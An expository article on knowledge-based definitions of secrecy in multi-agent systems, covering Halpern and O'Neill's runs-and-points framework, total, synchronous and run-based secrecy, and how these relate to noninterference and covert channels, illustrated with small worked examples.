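# Knowledge-based definitions of secrecy in multi-agent systems, and their use for defining non-deception and non-manipulation

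## What does it mean for an observer to know something about a system?

In computer security, a knowledge-based definition of secrecy defines a secret by what an observer could work out. One agent keeps its state secret from a second agent if the second can never use everything it has seen to rule out any state the first might be in. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* (Halpern and O'Neill, 2018) gives the standard general account. It is based on epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, which philosophers began to develop in the 1950s and computer scientists later adopted to analyse protocols, databases and networks.

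The same tools might also help define what honesty requires of an adviser. A doctor, lawyer or AI assistant is useful only if they affect what people think or do, so defining honesty as a ban on all influence would rule out good advice along with lies. A condition on what the person ends up knowing looks more promising, since advice can meet it and still have an effect. Whether such a condition can define honesty depends heavily on what "know" means, and everyday usage is too loose to settle that.

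### States, runs and points

In this framework, an agent can be a person, a program or a piece of hardware. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), who set out the framework in their textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*, find it useful to ascribe knowledge even to wires. Saying that a wire knows something describes what its state reveals about the rest of the system, and doesn't imply that the wire has a mind.

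At each moment, every agent is in some *local state*, which contains all the information the agent has. The local state of someone at a terminal might contain a password, the messages she has sent and received, and the reading on her clock. With n agents, the *global state* is a tuple (sₑ, s₁, …, sₙ), where sₑ is the state of the environment and the other entries are the agents' local states. The environment's state contains everything relevant that no agent's state contains.

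A *run* assigns a global state to each time 0, 1, 2, and so on, and so completely describes one possible execution. A *point* (r, m) is a run r together with a time m. A *system* is the set of runs that the modeller treats as possible.

Write rᵢ(m) for the local state of agent i at the point (r, m). The agent's *information set* at that point is

{ (r′, m′) : r′ᵢ(m′) = rᵢ(m) },

which collects every point, in any run and at any time, where agent i has exactly the local state it has now. The agent has no way to tell these points apart.

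Agent i knows a fact φ at a point, written Kᵢφ, if φ is true at every point in i's information set there. Agent i considers φ possible, written Pᵢφ, if φ is true at one or more of those points. So i considers φ possible exactly when i does not know that φ is false. Fagin and colleagues give the example of a man walking through San Francisco on a sunny day with no news from London. It is sunny in San Francisco in every situation he considers possible, so he knows it is sunny there. It is raining in London in only some of those situations, so he does not know whether it is raining there.

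### One secret bit

A small example shows how the definition works. Bob has a secret bit, 0 or 1, from time 0. Alice has a screen, which is blank at time 0. A program then tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the program shows Bob's bit on Alice's screen, and if it lands tails, it shows the opposite bit. The screen doesn't change after time 1. Alice's local state consists of the time and what is on her screen, Bob's consists of the time and his bit, and the coin's outcome is part of the environment's state. The two possible bits and two coin outcomes give four runs.

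| Run | Bob's bit | Coin | Alice's screen at time 1 | Alice's information set at time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | heads | 0 | (a, 1), (d, 1) |
| b | 0 | tails | 1 | (b, 1), (c, 1) |
| c | 1 | heads | 1 | (b, 1), (c, 1) |
| d | 1 | tails | 0 | (a, 1), (d, 1) |

At time 0 Alice has the same local state in every run, so her information set at each of the four starting points is {(a, 0), (b, 0), (c, 0), (d, 0)}. She knows the time and that her screen is blank, but she does not know Bob's bit or what the screen is about to show.

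At time 1 in run a, the screen shows 0 and her information set shrinks to (a, 1) and (d, 1), so she now knows what is on the screen. Bob's bit is 0 at one of these points and 1 at the other, so she considers both values possible and does not know his bit. The same holds at (d, 1). At (b, 1) and (c, 1), she knows that the screen shows 1, but Bob's bit again differs between the two points, so she does not know it. At every later time, only the clock reading is different.

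Alice has still learned how Bob's bit and the coin are related, but she has learned nothing about the bit alone. Because her screen shows 0, she knows that Bob's bit is 0 if the coin came up heads and 1 if it came up tails. If she later learned how the coin fell, she would know the bit.

Agents can also know things about what other agents know. Bob does not see the coin, so at time 1 in run a he cannot rule out run b, and he does not know what Alice's screen shows. But in both runs Alice does not know his bit, so Bob knows that she does not know it. To work this out, we need run b in the model, even though Alice, who sees a 0, has already excluded it.

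Now suppose the program has a bug and copies every 1 unaltered, whatever the coin does. Then there is no run in which Bob's bit is 1 and Alice sees 0. If she sees 0, her information set contains the single point (a, 1), so she knows that Bob's bit is 0. The bit, the coin and the screen in run a are the same as before, but Alice's knowledge has changed because an alternative to run a is no longer possible.

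Claude Shannon made the same observation about ciphers in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). The sender uses only one key, but the other keys the sender might have used matter to the enemy as much as the actual one, and without them there would be no secrecy.

The definition awkwardly assumes that Alice, in effect, knows how the system works. It computes her information set from the runs that can actually happen, so under the buggy program she counts as knowing Bob's bit even if no one has told her about the bug. Shannon openly made the same assumption about his codebreaker and called it "pessimistic and hence safe". He also showed how to relax it. If the codebreaker does not know which kind of cipher the sender chose, that choice can count as part of the key. Similarly, the runs of both the correct and the buggy program can be put into a single system. Alice, seeing 0, then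 cannot exclude run d of the correct program, so she no longer knows the bit. Halpern and O'Neill leave the choice of runs to the modeller, and in practice expect a protocol or a program to generate them. A claim about what someone knows is therefore reliable only if the modeller has included the right runs.

### Clocks and memory

Two standard assumptions concern time. A system is *synchronous* if every agent always knows what time it is. Formally, whenever rᵢ(m) = r′ᵢ(m′) for some agent i, m = m′. Bob and Alice's system is synchronous because each of their local states includes a clock reading. Without her clock, Alice's local state would stay the same from time 1 onwards. In run a, her information set would contain (a, 1), (a, 2), (a, 3) and so on, along with the matching points of run d. She would still know as much about Bob's bit, but she would not know how long the 0 had been on her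 screen.

*Perfect recall* means that an agent never forgets the local states it has been through. Halpern and O'Neill define it using the list of local states an agent has passed through up to a given point, with consecutive repetitions removed, so that the history s, s, s′, s becomes s, s′, s. (Without a clock, an agent cannot count how long it stayed in one state.) The agent has perfect recall if this list is the same at any two points it cannot tell apart.

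Alice has perfect recall as long as the bit stays on her screen. If the screen instead goes blank at time 2 and she keeps no note, her local state at time 2 is the same in all four runs, even though her history differs between them. She knew at time 1 which bit had appeared, but she no longer knows at time 2. With perfect recall, once an agent has ruled out a run, that run stays ruled out. Security models nearly always assume perfect recall, usually implicitly.

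### What kind of knower this is

Two properties of K matter for everything built on it. The simpler one is that whatever an agent knows is true. An information set always includes the point where the agent actually is, so a fact that holds throughout the set holds at that point. Philosophers have treated this as the main difference between knowledge and belief, since beliefs can be false. Someone who believes a lie does not know what the liar told them.

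The guarantee depends on the model including what really happens. In the San Francisco example, the man knows it is sunny only because the model leaves out the possibility that it is pouring and he is hallucinating, as Fagin and colleagues admit in passing.

The other property is *logical omniscience*, which means that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If φ and φ ⇒ ψ are both true throughout an information set, then so is ψ, so Kᵢφ and Kᵢ(φ ⇒ ψ) together imply Kᵢψ. Agents also know everything that is true at all points of the system, including every theorem of logic, however hard the proof. They also know which facts they know and which they do not.

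Real reasoners are not like this, as the well-known muddy children puzzle illustrates. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see every forehead but their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if they are muddy. They answer truthfully and simultaneously. Suppose two are muddy. Both say no the first time, since each can see another muddy child. Each then reasons that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and said yes the first time. So both say yes the second time. With k muddy children, the muddy ones say yes in the kth round.

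By the definition of K, an agent knows whatever follows from the information it holds, whether or not it has drawn the conclusion. A child who is slow at this kind of reasoning has the same information as the others and so knows just as much in this sense, yet cannot answer the question.

Exaggerating an observer's reasoning ability is mostly harmless when defining secrecy. If a perfect reasoner who understands the whole system cannot find out Bob's bit, neither can a person who reasons less well and knows less about the system. But some secrets that are safe in practice fail the test. Halpern and O'Neill point out that an agent with unlimited computing power can factor large numbers and decrypt messages that no real eavesdropper could read. The same exaggeration makes a rule too easy to satisfy if it requires that somebody *come* to know something. A patient handed a thousand pages of test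 results would count as knowing the diagnosis they imply, even without having worked it out.

### From ciphers to knowledge

Shannon's 1949 paper is the earliest precursor of these definitions. Shannon called a cipher perfectly secret if intercepting the coded message does not change the probability an enemy gives to each possible original. The coded message and the original are then statistically independent. He showed that perfect secrecy is possible for a finite number of messages, but requires at least as many keys as messages. Alice and Bob's coin, if it is fair, provides such a key, since there are two messages and the coin can land two ways. Shannon already described the enemy's position as a kind of knowledge, consisting of propositions with probabilities attached.

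Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, began from actions instead. They modelled a computer as a machine that changes state when users give commands and shows each user some output, and they introduced *noninterference*. Group A is noninterfering with group B if nothing A's members do affects what B's members see. This means that deleting all of A's commands from any sequence of inputs leaves B's outputs unchanged. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, calls this deletion purging.

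This is a simple, strict rule for keeping classified users from affecting unclassified ones. It cannot work between an adviser and a client, because it would ban all influence, and any advice that reaches the client changes what the client sees.

In 1986, David Sutherland returned to the question of what an observer can infer, and defined *nondeducibility*. He described a system as a set of possible worlds, with each user's view as a function of the world. No information flows if nothing the low-level user could see rules out anything the high-level user might be doing. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* (1990) restated this in terms of probability, which makes it easier to relate to Shannon. Let H be any possible assignment of values to the secret part of the system and L any possible assignment to the visible part. Shannon's independence requires p(H | L) = p(H), so seeing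 L doesn't change the probability of H. Nondeducibility requires only p(H | L) > 0, which allows L to change the probability of H as long as it never rules H out.

Halpern and O'Neill presented their account at a computer security workshop in 2002 and published a journal version in 2008; the freely available manuscript is dated 2018. They thought that the technical complexity of some work on noninterference had hidden how simple the older idea of independence was, and they set out to recover that idea for agents who interact over time. Many definitions of noninterference described a system purely by its sequences of inputs and outputs, which makes it hard to deal with deadlock or with agents who have only a rough idea of the time. Runs and local states can represent both. The definitions of secrecy they give before adding probabilities use only information sets, and depend on which of Alice's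 sets overlap with which of Bob's.

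## When does one agent keep its state secret from another?

Halpern and O'Neill's definitions compare the observer's information sets with those of the agent who has something to hide. Write 𝒦ᵢ(r, m) for agent i's information set at the point (r, m). (The script letter keeps the set apart from the knowledge operator Kᵢ.) Halpern and O'Neill say that agent j maintains *total secrecy* with respect to agent i if

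𝒦ᵢ(r, m) ∩ 𝒦ⱼ(r′, m′) ≠ ∅ for all points (r, m) and (r′, m′).

The point (r, m) determines what the observer i sees now, and (r′, m′) determines a state of j, which can be any state j could ever be in. At a point in both sets, i sees exactly what it sees now while j is in that other state. If at least one such point exists for every choice of (r, m) and (r′, m′), however improbable that point is, i can never rule out any of j's states.

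In the earlier example of Bob's secret bit and Alice's screen, we first assume that neither agent has a clock. Bob has two local states, one for each bit. If his bit is 0, his information set is all points of runs a and b, and if it is 1, all points of runs c and d. Alice has three local states. If her screen is blank, her information set is the starting points of all four runs. If it shows 0, the set is all later points of a and d, and if it shows 1, all later points of b and c. Each of Alice's sets contains points where Bob's bit is 0 and points where it is 1, so each overlaps both of Bob's sets, and Bob maintains total secrecy.

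Total secrecy fails once Alice and Bob have their clocks back. At time 1 in run a, Alice's information set contains only points at time 1, while Bob's at time 0 contains only points at time 0, so the two sets do not overlap. Yet Alice knows no more about Bob's bit than she did before, because she has ruled out only the states in which Bob's clock shows some other time.

Halpern and O'Neill consider total secrecy "too strong to be useful" for almost any imaginable system, and clocks are one reason. In a synchronous system, the observer knows the time and knows that the other agent knows it too, so the observer can rule out all of the other agent's states that belong to a different time. Even with a rough clock, the observer can rule out states that occur only in the distant past or future.

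The other reason is that total secrecy protects everything in j's state. Suppose Bob can see Alice's screen as well as his own bit, as a supervisor might monitor a junior colleague's terminal. When her screen shows 0, Alice can rule out every state in which Bob sees a 1 there, but she still cannot tell what his bit is. Total secrecy fails here even though information flows only from Alice to Bob. This fits Biskup and Tadros (2010), who describe total secrecy as permitting no information flow at all.

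### Protecting part of a state

If only part of Bob's state matters, the definition can be limited to that part. A *j-information function* f assigns each point a value that depends only on j's local state. Agent j maintains *total f-secrecy* with respect to i if, for every point (r, m) and every value v that f can take, 𝒦ᵢ(r, m) contains a point where f has the value v. If f returns j's whole local state, total f-secrecy is the same as total secrecy.

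Let f be Bob's bit. Each of Alice's information sets contains a point where the bit is 0 and a point where it is 1, so Bob maintains total f-secrecy from Alice. This holds whether or not he has a clock or can see her screen, because f depends only on the bit.

The choice of f needs care, because two things can each be secret while their combination is not. If Bob sees Alice's screen, he can work out from it and his bit how the coin fell. From time 1 onwards, Alice cannot rule out either value of the bit or either result of the toss, but she can rule out two of the four combinations. If her screen shows 0, Bob does not have a 0 with tails or a 1 with heads. A modeller who checked the bit and the coin separately would not notice that Alice could work out the bit if she learned how the coin fell.

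Halpern and O'Neill regard information functions as a technically trivial generalisation, because one can always invent an extra agent whose entire local state is the value of f. Total f-secrecy for Bob is then total secrecy for this invented agent, so every theorem about an agent's whole state also applies to parts of that state. The remaining definitions are therefore stated only for whole states.

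### Letting the observer know the time

The clock problem has a different repair, which lists what the observer is free to rule out. An *i-allowability function* C assigns to each point (r, m) a set of points C(r, m). At (r, m), agent i may rule out anything outside this set. The only restriction is that C(r, m) must include all of 𝒦ᵢ(r, m), since i has not ruled out the points it still considers possible. Agent j maintains *C-secrecy* with respect to i if

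𝒦ᵢ(r, m) ∩ 𝒦ⱼ(r′, m′) ≠ ∅ for every point (r, m) and every (r′, m′) in C(r, m).

If C(r, m) always contains every point in the system, C-secrecy is total secrecy.

To let the observer know the time, let C(r, m) be all the points at time m. Halpern and O'Neill call the result *synchronous secrecy*. In a synchronous system it means that, at each time, every information set the observer could have overlaps every information set the other agent could have at that same time. (For systems described by synchronised inputs and outputs, this is essentially an older condition called separability.)

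Bob and Alice's system satisfies this definition even with clocks. At each time, every information set Alice could have contains points for each value of the bit, so it overlaps both of the information sets Bob could have at that time.

An allowability function can also describe an observer with a rough clock. If agents know the time to within a tolerance ε, then C(r, m) is the set of points (r′, m′) with |m − m′| ≤ ε. Earlier work on security mostly assumed either exact clocks or none. Halpern and O'Neill believe that any definition for the cases in between will need something like an allowability function.

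This flexibility can make the definition trivial. The smallest set it permits is C(r, m) = 𝒦ᵢ(r, m), and with that choice C-secrecy holds in every system, because any point (r′, m′) in 𝒦ᵢ(r, m) also belongs to 𝒦ⱼ(r′, m′), so the two sets overlap. This choice of C allows Alice to learn whatever she does learn. Even the buggy program satisfies it, although the program reveals Bob's state whenever Alice sees a 0. A claim of C-secrecy therefore means little without an independent reason for the choice of C, such as the fact that everyone has a clock.

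### Looking at whole runs

Another way to deal with time is to compare runs instead of points. For a set of points U, let ℛ(U) be the set of runs that pass through at least one point in U. Agent j maintains *run-based secrecy* with respect to i if

ℛ(𝒦ᵢ(r, m)) ∩ ℛ(𝒦ⱼ(r′, m′)) ≠ ∅ for all points (r, m) and (r′, m′).

In other words, for any state of the observer and any state of j, some run contains both, though perhaps at different times. So the observer can never rule out that j is in a given state now, was in it earlier, or will be in it later.

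With clocks, each of Alice's information sets contains points from all four runs, from a and d, or from b and c. Each of Bob's contains points from a and b, or from c and d. Each of her sets shares a run with each of his, so run-based secrecy holds. The table shows which of the four definitions each version of the system satisfies.

| Version of the system | Total secrecy | Total f-secrecy (f = Bob's bit) | Synchronous secrecy | Run-based secrecy |
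|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clocks | holds | holds | does not apply | holds |
| Clocks | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Clocks, and Bob sees Alice's screen | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| Clocks, and the program has the bug | fails | fails | fails | fails |

Total secrecy implies run-based secrecy, since two sets that share a point also share the run it lies on. The converse is false, and the difference can matter. Suppose there are two runs, and Bob has a file that is closed at time 0 in both. In one run it stays closed forever, and in the other he opens it at time 1 and leaves it open. A light on Alice's desk is on whenever the file is open, and neither Alice nor Bob has a clock.

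When the light is on, Alice knows that the file is open, so Bob's current state is not secret from her. But run-based secrecy still holds. The run in which Bob opens the file passes through both of his states, closed and then open, and through both of Alice's, so it provides all the overlaps the definition requires. Alice can never rule out that the file is closed at some point in the run, because it was closed at the start.

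Halpern and O'Neill describe run-based secrecy as still very strong, though much more reasonable than total secrecy. Without clocks, however, it can be very weak, as in the file example. With clocks, it correctly fails in that example, because Bob's state "closed at time 1" occurs only in the run where he never opens the file, while "light on at time 1" occurs only in the other run.

### When agents forget

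Synchronous secrecy stops the observer from learning about j's present state, but its definition doesn't directly cover j's past or future states. Halpern and O'Neill prove that if the system is synchronous and both agents have perfect recall, synchronous secrecy is equivalent to run-based secrecy, and so protects those states too (Proposition 3.10).

To see why, assume synchronous secrecy, and take any state Alice can have at time m and any state Bob can have at time m′. We need to show that a single run contains both states.

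- If Bob's state is the earlier one, follow his run forward to time m and note the state he is in by then. Synchronous secrecy supplies a run in which Alice has her state at time m and Bob has this later state. Since Bob forgets nothing, he must have passed through his earlier state in this run too.
- If Alice's state is the earlier one, follow her run forward to time m′ instead. Synchronous secrecy supplies a run that joins her later state to Bob's, and her memory guarantees that she passed through the earlier one.

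For the converse, suppose run-based secrecy holds and take two states that both occur at time m. Some run contains both states, and they must occur together in that run at time m because each state includes the time, which is the only assumption about the system that this direction uses.

Perfect recall gives a similar result for rough clocks. Halpern and O'Neill show that C-secrecy implies run-based secrecy if both agents have perfect recall and C "depends only on timing" (Proposition 3.9). Roughly, this means that C matches stretches of time in different runs and keeps them in order.

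Their Example A.1 uses two runs to show what happens without perfect recall. In each pair below, agent 1's local state comes first and agent 2's second, and the numbers mark the time.

| Run | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | (X, A) | (Y₁, B₁) | (Y₂, B₂) | and so on |
| r₂ | (Z, A) | (Y₁, C₁) | (Y₂, C₂) | and so on |

At time 0, agent 1 is in state X in one run and state Z in the other, so it knows which run it is in. From time 1 onwards, its state is the same in both runs, so it has forgotten which one it is in.

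Agent 2 maintains synchronous secrecy with respect to agent 1. At time 0 agent 2 can only be in state A, so there is nothing for agent 1 to rule out, and at time 1 agent 1 cannot tell whether agent 2 is in B₁ or C₁. But run-based secrecy fails, because Z occurs only in r₂ and B₁ occurs only in r₁. When agent 1 is in state Z at time 0, it knows that agent 2 will never be in state B₁, though it no longer knows this at time 1.

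The same two runs show a different failure if agent 2 is the observer. Agent 2 has perfect recall, and when it reaches B₁, it learns that agent 1 started in X. Synchronous secrecy still holds, because agent 1 is in Y₁ by then whichever way it started. Similarly, if Bob deleted his bit and Alice's screen then displayed it, she would learn what the bit had been but nothing about what Bob has now.

Halpern and O'Neill conclude that one should prove secrecy assuming that agents have perfect recall, rather than rely on them to forget. Assuming that the observer forgets nothing is ordinary caution. Assuming the same of the agent with the secret prevents a system from satisfying the definition merely because that agent erases its own copy of the secret before the leak.

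### Which facts must the observer not know?

The abstract of the 2002 workshop version, in the *Proceedings 15th IEEE Computer Security Foundations Workshop CSFW-15*, describes secrets as facts that low-level agents, meaning those without clearance, are never allowed to know. This is closer to how people usually think of a secret than a pattern of overlapping sets is. The overlap definitions are equivalent to conditions of this kind, once we specify which facts count as facts about j.

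A fact φ is *local* to agent j, or j-local, if it has the same truth value at any two points where j has the same local state. Equivalently, j knows at every point whether φ is true (Kⱼφ ∨ Kⱼ¬φ). The set of points where a j-local fact is true is a union of j's information sets (Proposition 3.11).

"Bob's bit is 0" is local to Bob, but "Alice's screen shows 0" is local to him only if he can see her screen. "If the coin came up heads, Bob's bit is 0" is not local to Bob, because it is false in run c and true in run d, and he cannot tell those runs apart. Alice learns exactly this fact when her screen shows 0. Although the fact involves Bob's bit, learning it does not breach secrecy, because it also depends on the coin.

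Theorem 3.12 makes the connection exact. Agent j maintains C-secrecy with respect to i if and only if the following holds at every point (r, m), under every interpretation:

if φ is j-local and true at some point in C(r, m), then Pᵢφ is true at (r, m).

An *interpretation* specifies which basic sentences are true in which global states. The theorem covers every interpretation so that secrecy doesn't depend on which facts the modeller chose to express as basic sentences.

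To prove this, assume C-secrecy, and let φ be a j-local fact that is true at some point (r′, m′) in C(r, m). By C-secrecy, 𝒦ᵢ(r, m) and 𝒦ⱼ(r′, m′) share a point. Agent j has the same local state there as at (r′, m′), so φ is true there too. The shared point is also in i's information set, so i considers φ possible.

For the converse, take any (r, m) and any (r′, m′) in C(r, m). Choose an interpretation with a sentence p that is true exactly at the points in 𝒦ⱼ(r′, m′), which are the points where j has the same local state as at (r′, m′). Then p is j-local and true at (r′, m′), so by assumption i considers p possible at (r, m). Hence some point in 𝒦ᵢ(r, m) is also in 𝒦ⱼ(r′, m′), as C-secrecy requires.

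Total secrecy is the case where C(r, m) contains every point. The theorem then reduces to Corollary 3.13, by which j maintains total secrecy with respect to i exactly when i always considers possible every j-local fact that is true at some point in the system.

Equivalently, under total secrecy i never knows a j-local fact unless it is true at every point in the system and so reveals nothing. Suppose i knew a j-local fact φ that was false at some point. The negation of a j-local fact is also j-local, so ¬φ would be a j-local fact that is true somewhere and that i did not consider possible, which total secrecy forbids. If Bob and Alice have clocks, for example, Alice's knowledge of the fact "Bob's clock reads 1" violates total secrecy. The fact is local to Bob, and Alice knows it at time 1, but it is false at every other time.

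The condition for run-based secrecy uses ◇φ, which means that φ is true at some time in the current run, whether past, present or future. By Theorem 3.14, j maintains run-based secrecy with respect to i if and only if, under every interpretation, Pᵢ◇φ is true at every point for each j-local φ that is true at some point in the system. The proof follows the same steps, with a shared run in place of a shared point.

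Run-based secrecy forbids the observer from knowing that such a fact is false throughout the current run, but it allows the observer to know whether the fact is true now. When the light on Alice's desk is on, she knows that the file is not closed, but she also knows that it was closed earlier, which is enough to satisfy the theorem's condition. By contrast, agent 1 in state Z of Example A.1 knows that "agent 2 is in state B₁" is false throughout the run, which the theorem rules out.

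### Does secrecy run both ways?

Total secrecy is symmetric. If Bob maintains it with respect to Alice, every one of his information sets overlaps every one of hers, so she also maintains it with respect to him. Run-based secrecy is symmetric too, as is synchronous secrecy in synchronous systems. This symmetry looks odd in computer security, where the usual aim is to hide cleared users' activity from uncleared users, but not the reverse.

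The symmetry goes back to Sutherland's nondeducibility. Write W for his set of possible worlds, and g and h for the functions that give the two users' views. No information flows from g to h if, for all worlds w and w′ in W, there is a world w″ in W such that

g(w″) = g(w) and h(w″) = h(w′).

In Sutherland's model, as presented in Purdue University's lecture slides *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels*, each world is one complete execution of the system, and no information flows exactly when the combined function g × h is onto. That is, each value of g occurs together with each value of h in some world. The condition is symmetric in g and h. In the slides' stream cipher example, one cleared user writes a message, another generates a random string, and an uncleared user sees the exclusive-or of the two (each output bit is 1 if exactly one of the two input bits is 1). Any message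 is compatible with what the uncleared user sees, so the system is secure by Sutherland's definition. The example of Bob's bit and the coin works the same way.

Total f-secrecy is a special case of nondeducibility in which the worlds are the points of the system, g is the observer's local state, and h is f. Because each world is a moment in an execution, we can use the definition to track what the observer can rule out over time.

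McLean took the symmetry as a sign that nondeducibility describes whether information is shared, not which way it flows. He thought it suited systems that must keep two compartments apart, but not systems where information may pass from uncleared users to cleared ones. In his main example, a classified audit log records whatever an uncleared user writes to a file. The log and the file are then correlated, and nondeducibility cannot distinguish this harmless arrangement from a leak from the log to the file.

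Halpern and O'Neill answer that the symmetry is between g and h, and that it usually disappears once f picks out part of one agent's state. If Bob keeps his bit secret from Alice but can see her screen, her screen is not secret from him. It may not make sense to ask whether Alice maintains f-secrecy with respect to Bob, because f is a function of his state, not hers. Secrecy is still symmetric between Alice and the invented agent who sees only Bob's bit, and who, unlike Bob, cannot tell what is on her screen.

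This handles auditing, provided that f leaves out the log. But a definition that leaves things out may omit information that needs protection. McLean describes nondeducibility as protecting only what cleared users put into the system, and he objects that much of what needs protection is output. A program that generates cryptographic keys, for example, may turn an unclassified seed into a classified key.

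Another of McLean's examples is harder to deal with. An uncleared user picks a number from some set. The system shows it to a cleared user, who must then enter a different number from the same set. The uncleared user can therefore rule out one value of the cleared user's number. If f is that number, the obvious thing to protect, total f-secrecy fails. McLean considers the system secure because the influence runs only from the uncleared user to the cleared one, and he argues that a real breach requires causal as well as statistical dependence. A suitable allowability function could permit this inference, but the modeller would have to notice that it was harmless and add the exception. The overlap test checks only whether the uncleared user can exclude a value, so the system fails even though she could exclude that value before the cleared user typed anything.

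## How do knowledge-based definitions relate to noninterference?

Noninterference limits Bob's influence on what Alice sees, while secrecy limits what she can infer about him. McLean's number-picking example shows that a system can satisfy one without the other. But when researchers extended noninterference to systems that make random choices, the resulting conditions were very nearly forms of secrecy.

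Goguen and Meseguer's test of deleting Bob's commands works only if the same commands always produce the same outputs. If the system also tosses coins, Alice's outputs can vary even when Bob's commands stay the same, so a difference between one execution with his commands and one without them doesn't show that the commands caused it. The test therefore had to be changed for such systems.

### Two conditions on traces

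The newer conditions compare whole sets of executions. A *synchronous trace* lists Alice's input, Bob's input, the output to Alice and the output to Bob at every time step. A trace system Σ is a set of infinite traces. For a trace τ, A(τ) is the sequence of Alice's inputs and outputs, B(τ) is the sequence of Bob's inputs and outputs, and Bᵢₙ(τ) is the sequence of Bob's inputs alone.

McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, introduced *separability*. It holds if, for all traces τ and τ′ in Σ, there is a trace τ″ in Σ such that

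A(τ″) = A(τ) and B(τ″) = B(τ′).

So anything Alice could do and see over a whole execution is compatible with anything Bob could do and see. *Generalized noninterference*, which McCullough proposed in 1987, puts no restriction on the outputs to Bob. It requires only a τ″ in Σ such that

A(τ″) = A(τ) and Bᵢₙ(τ″) = Bᵢₙ(τ′).

(This is McLean's version. McCullough's was slightly stricter, and allowed the outputs to Bob to change only after the point where his inputs changed.)

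Halpern and Petride's *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* uses a small system to distinguish generalized noninterference from separability. Alice and Bob each pick a bit and enter it at every step. Alice sees her own bit, and Bob sees the exclusive-or of the two bits. The system satisfies generalized noninterference because nothing Alice sees depends on Bob, but it doesn't satisfy separability because Bob can work out Alice's bit.

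McLean thought separability was close to ideal, but only for systems where Alice's activity cannot affect Bob. Separability rules out the audit log from his earlier example, which generalized noninterference permits because the log is an output to Bob.

For a deterministic system that accepts any combination of inputs, generalized noninterference is equivalent to the original deletion test. If deleting Bob's inputs never changes Alice's outputs, then her outputs depend only on her own inputs, so whatever she sees is compatible with anything Bob might have entered. Conversely, if whatever she sees is compatible with any inputs from Bob, then it is compatible with Bob entering nothing. Since the system is deterministic, she would have seen the same thing if his inputs had been deleted.

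### Finite and infinite observations

To compare these conditions with secrecy, Halpern and O'Neill turn each trace into a run. At time m, Alice's local state is the list of her inputs and outputs over the first m steps, and Bob's is the list of his. The resulting system is synchronous, and both agents have perfect recall.

By their Proposition 6.3, Bob maintains synchronous secrecy with respect to Alice if Σ satisfies separability, and he maintains it for his inputs if Σ satisfies generalized noninterference. To see why the first claim holds, suppose Alice could have one state at time m and Bob could have another. Each state occurs at time m in some trace. By separability, Σ also contains a trace that combines Alice's side of the first trace with Bob's side of the second, so both states occur together at time m. The argument for Bob's inputs is the same.

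The converse fails, and the counterexample depends on infinity. Suppose a system contains only these traces, where k can be 0, 1, 2 and so on:

| Outputs to Alice | Bob's inputs |
|---|---|
| k zeros, then ones forever | zeros forever |
| k zeros, then ones forever | ones forever |
| zeros forever | zeros forever |

Alice can never work out Bob's inputs. If she has seen a 1, both of the first two rows remain possible. If she has seen only m zeros, Bob may still be entering ones, because the next value she sees may be a 1. Synchronous secrecy therefore holds, but separability and generalized noninterference fail, because no trace has Alice seeing zeros forever while Bob enters ones forever. An observer who had seen infinitely many zeros would know that Bob's inputs were zeros.

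No agent can finish observing an infinite run, and Halpern and O'Neill consider it unreasonable to assume that an agent's view includes all of it. The discrepancy disappears if the system is *limit closed*, meaning that it contains every trace whose finite beginnings all occur in the system. The system in the example is not limit closed. For every m, it contains a trace that begins with m zeros for Alice and m ones from Bob, but it doesn't contain the trace that continues this way forever. In effect, if Bob keeps entering ones, Alice will eventually see a 1, but there is no bound on how long this takes.

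Proposition 6.5 shows that, for limit-closed systems, separability is equivalent to synchronous secrecy, and generalized noninterference is equivalent to synchronous secrecy for Bob's inputs. To derive separability from synchronous secrecy, we combine Alice's side of one trace with Bob's side of another. Synchronous secrecy implies that the first m steps of this combination occur in the system for every m, so by limit closure the whole combination does too. For generalized noninterference, the traces found for different m may have different outputs to Bob. But only finitely many outputs are possible at each step, so we can choose a first output that occurs in the traces for infinitely many m, then a second output that follows it in infinitely many of those, and so on.

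Limit closure is a mild assumption. Halpern and Petride call it natural and common in practice, and note that the set of traces Bob can generate by following any fixed protocol is always limit closed.

Removing possible traces from a system can also make it violate either trace condition, as the buggy coin program illustrated for knowledge. McLean starts from a system in which every trace is possible, which is trivially separable. He then keeps only the traces where each of Bob's inputs reappears as Alice's next output, so Alice can read everything Bob enters. These traces were all possible in the original system too, so no single trace is secure or insecure by itself. Formal checks of such conditions therefore need logics that compare several runs.

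### A message that is not in the inputs

In the coin example, Bob's bit was safe because neither he nor Alice saw the coin. Wittbold and Johnson showed in 1990 what can happen if the sender sees it. In Halpern and O'Neill's simplified version, the system unpredictably chooses a bit at every step and shows it to Bob. At the next step, Bob enters a bit of his own, and the system shows Alice the exclusive-or of the two.

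| Bob's input at step k | Bit shown to Bob at step k − 1 | Output to Alice at step k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each output to Alice can occur with each input from Bob, so she can't rule out either input. The same is true of whole traces, because for any sequence of outputs to Alice and any sequence of inputs from Bob, the exclusive-or of the two sequences gives the bits the system must have shown Bob. The system therefore satisfies generalized noninterference.

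Yet Bob can send Alice any message. If he has just seen the bit y and wants to send x, he enters x ⊕ y (where ⊕ is exclusive-or), and Alice sees y ⊕ (x ⊕ y) = x. For example, if he sees 0, 1 and 1 in turn and wants to send 1, 0, 1, he enters 1, 1, 0. A malicious program running with Bob's clearance could leak a whole file this way without error.

O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong point out in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs* that the program never receives the secret, as an input or as the initial value of a variable. Bob enters only x ⊕ y, which on its own reveals nothing about x. Protecting everything he enters therefore does not protect x, the message he wants to send.

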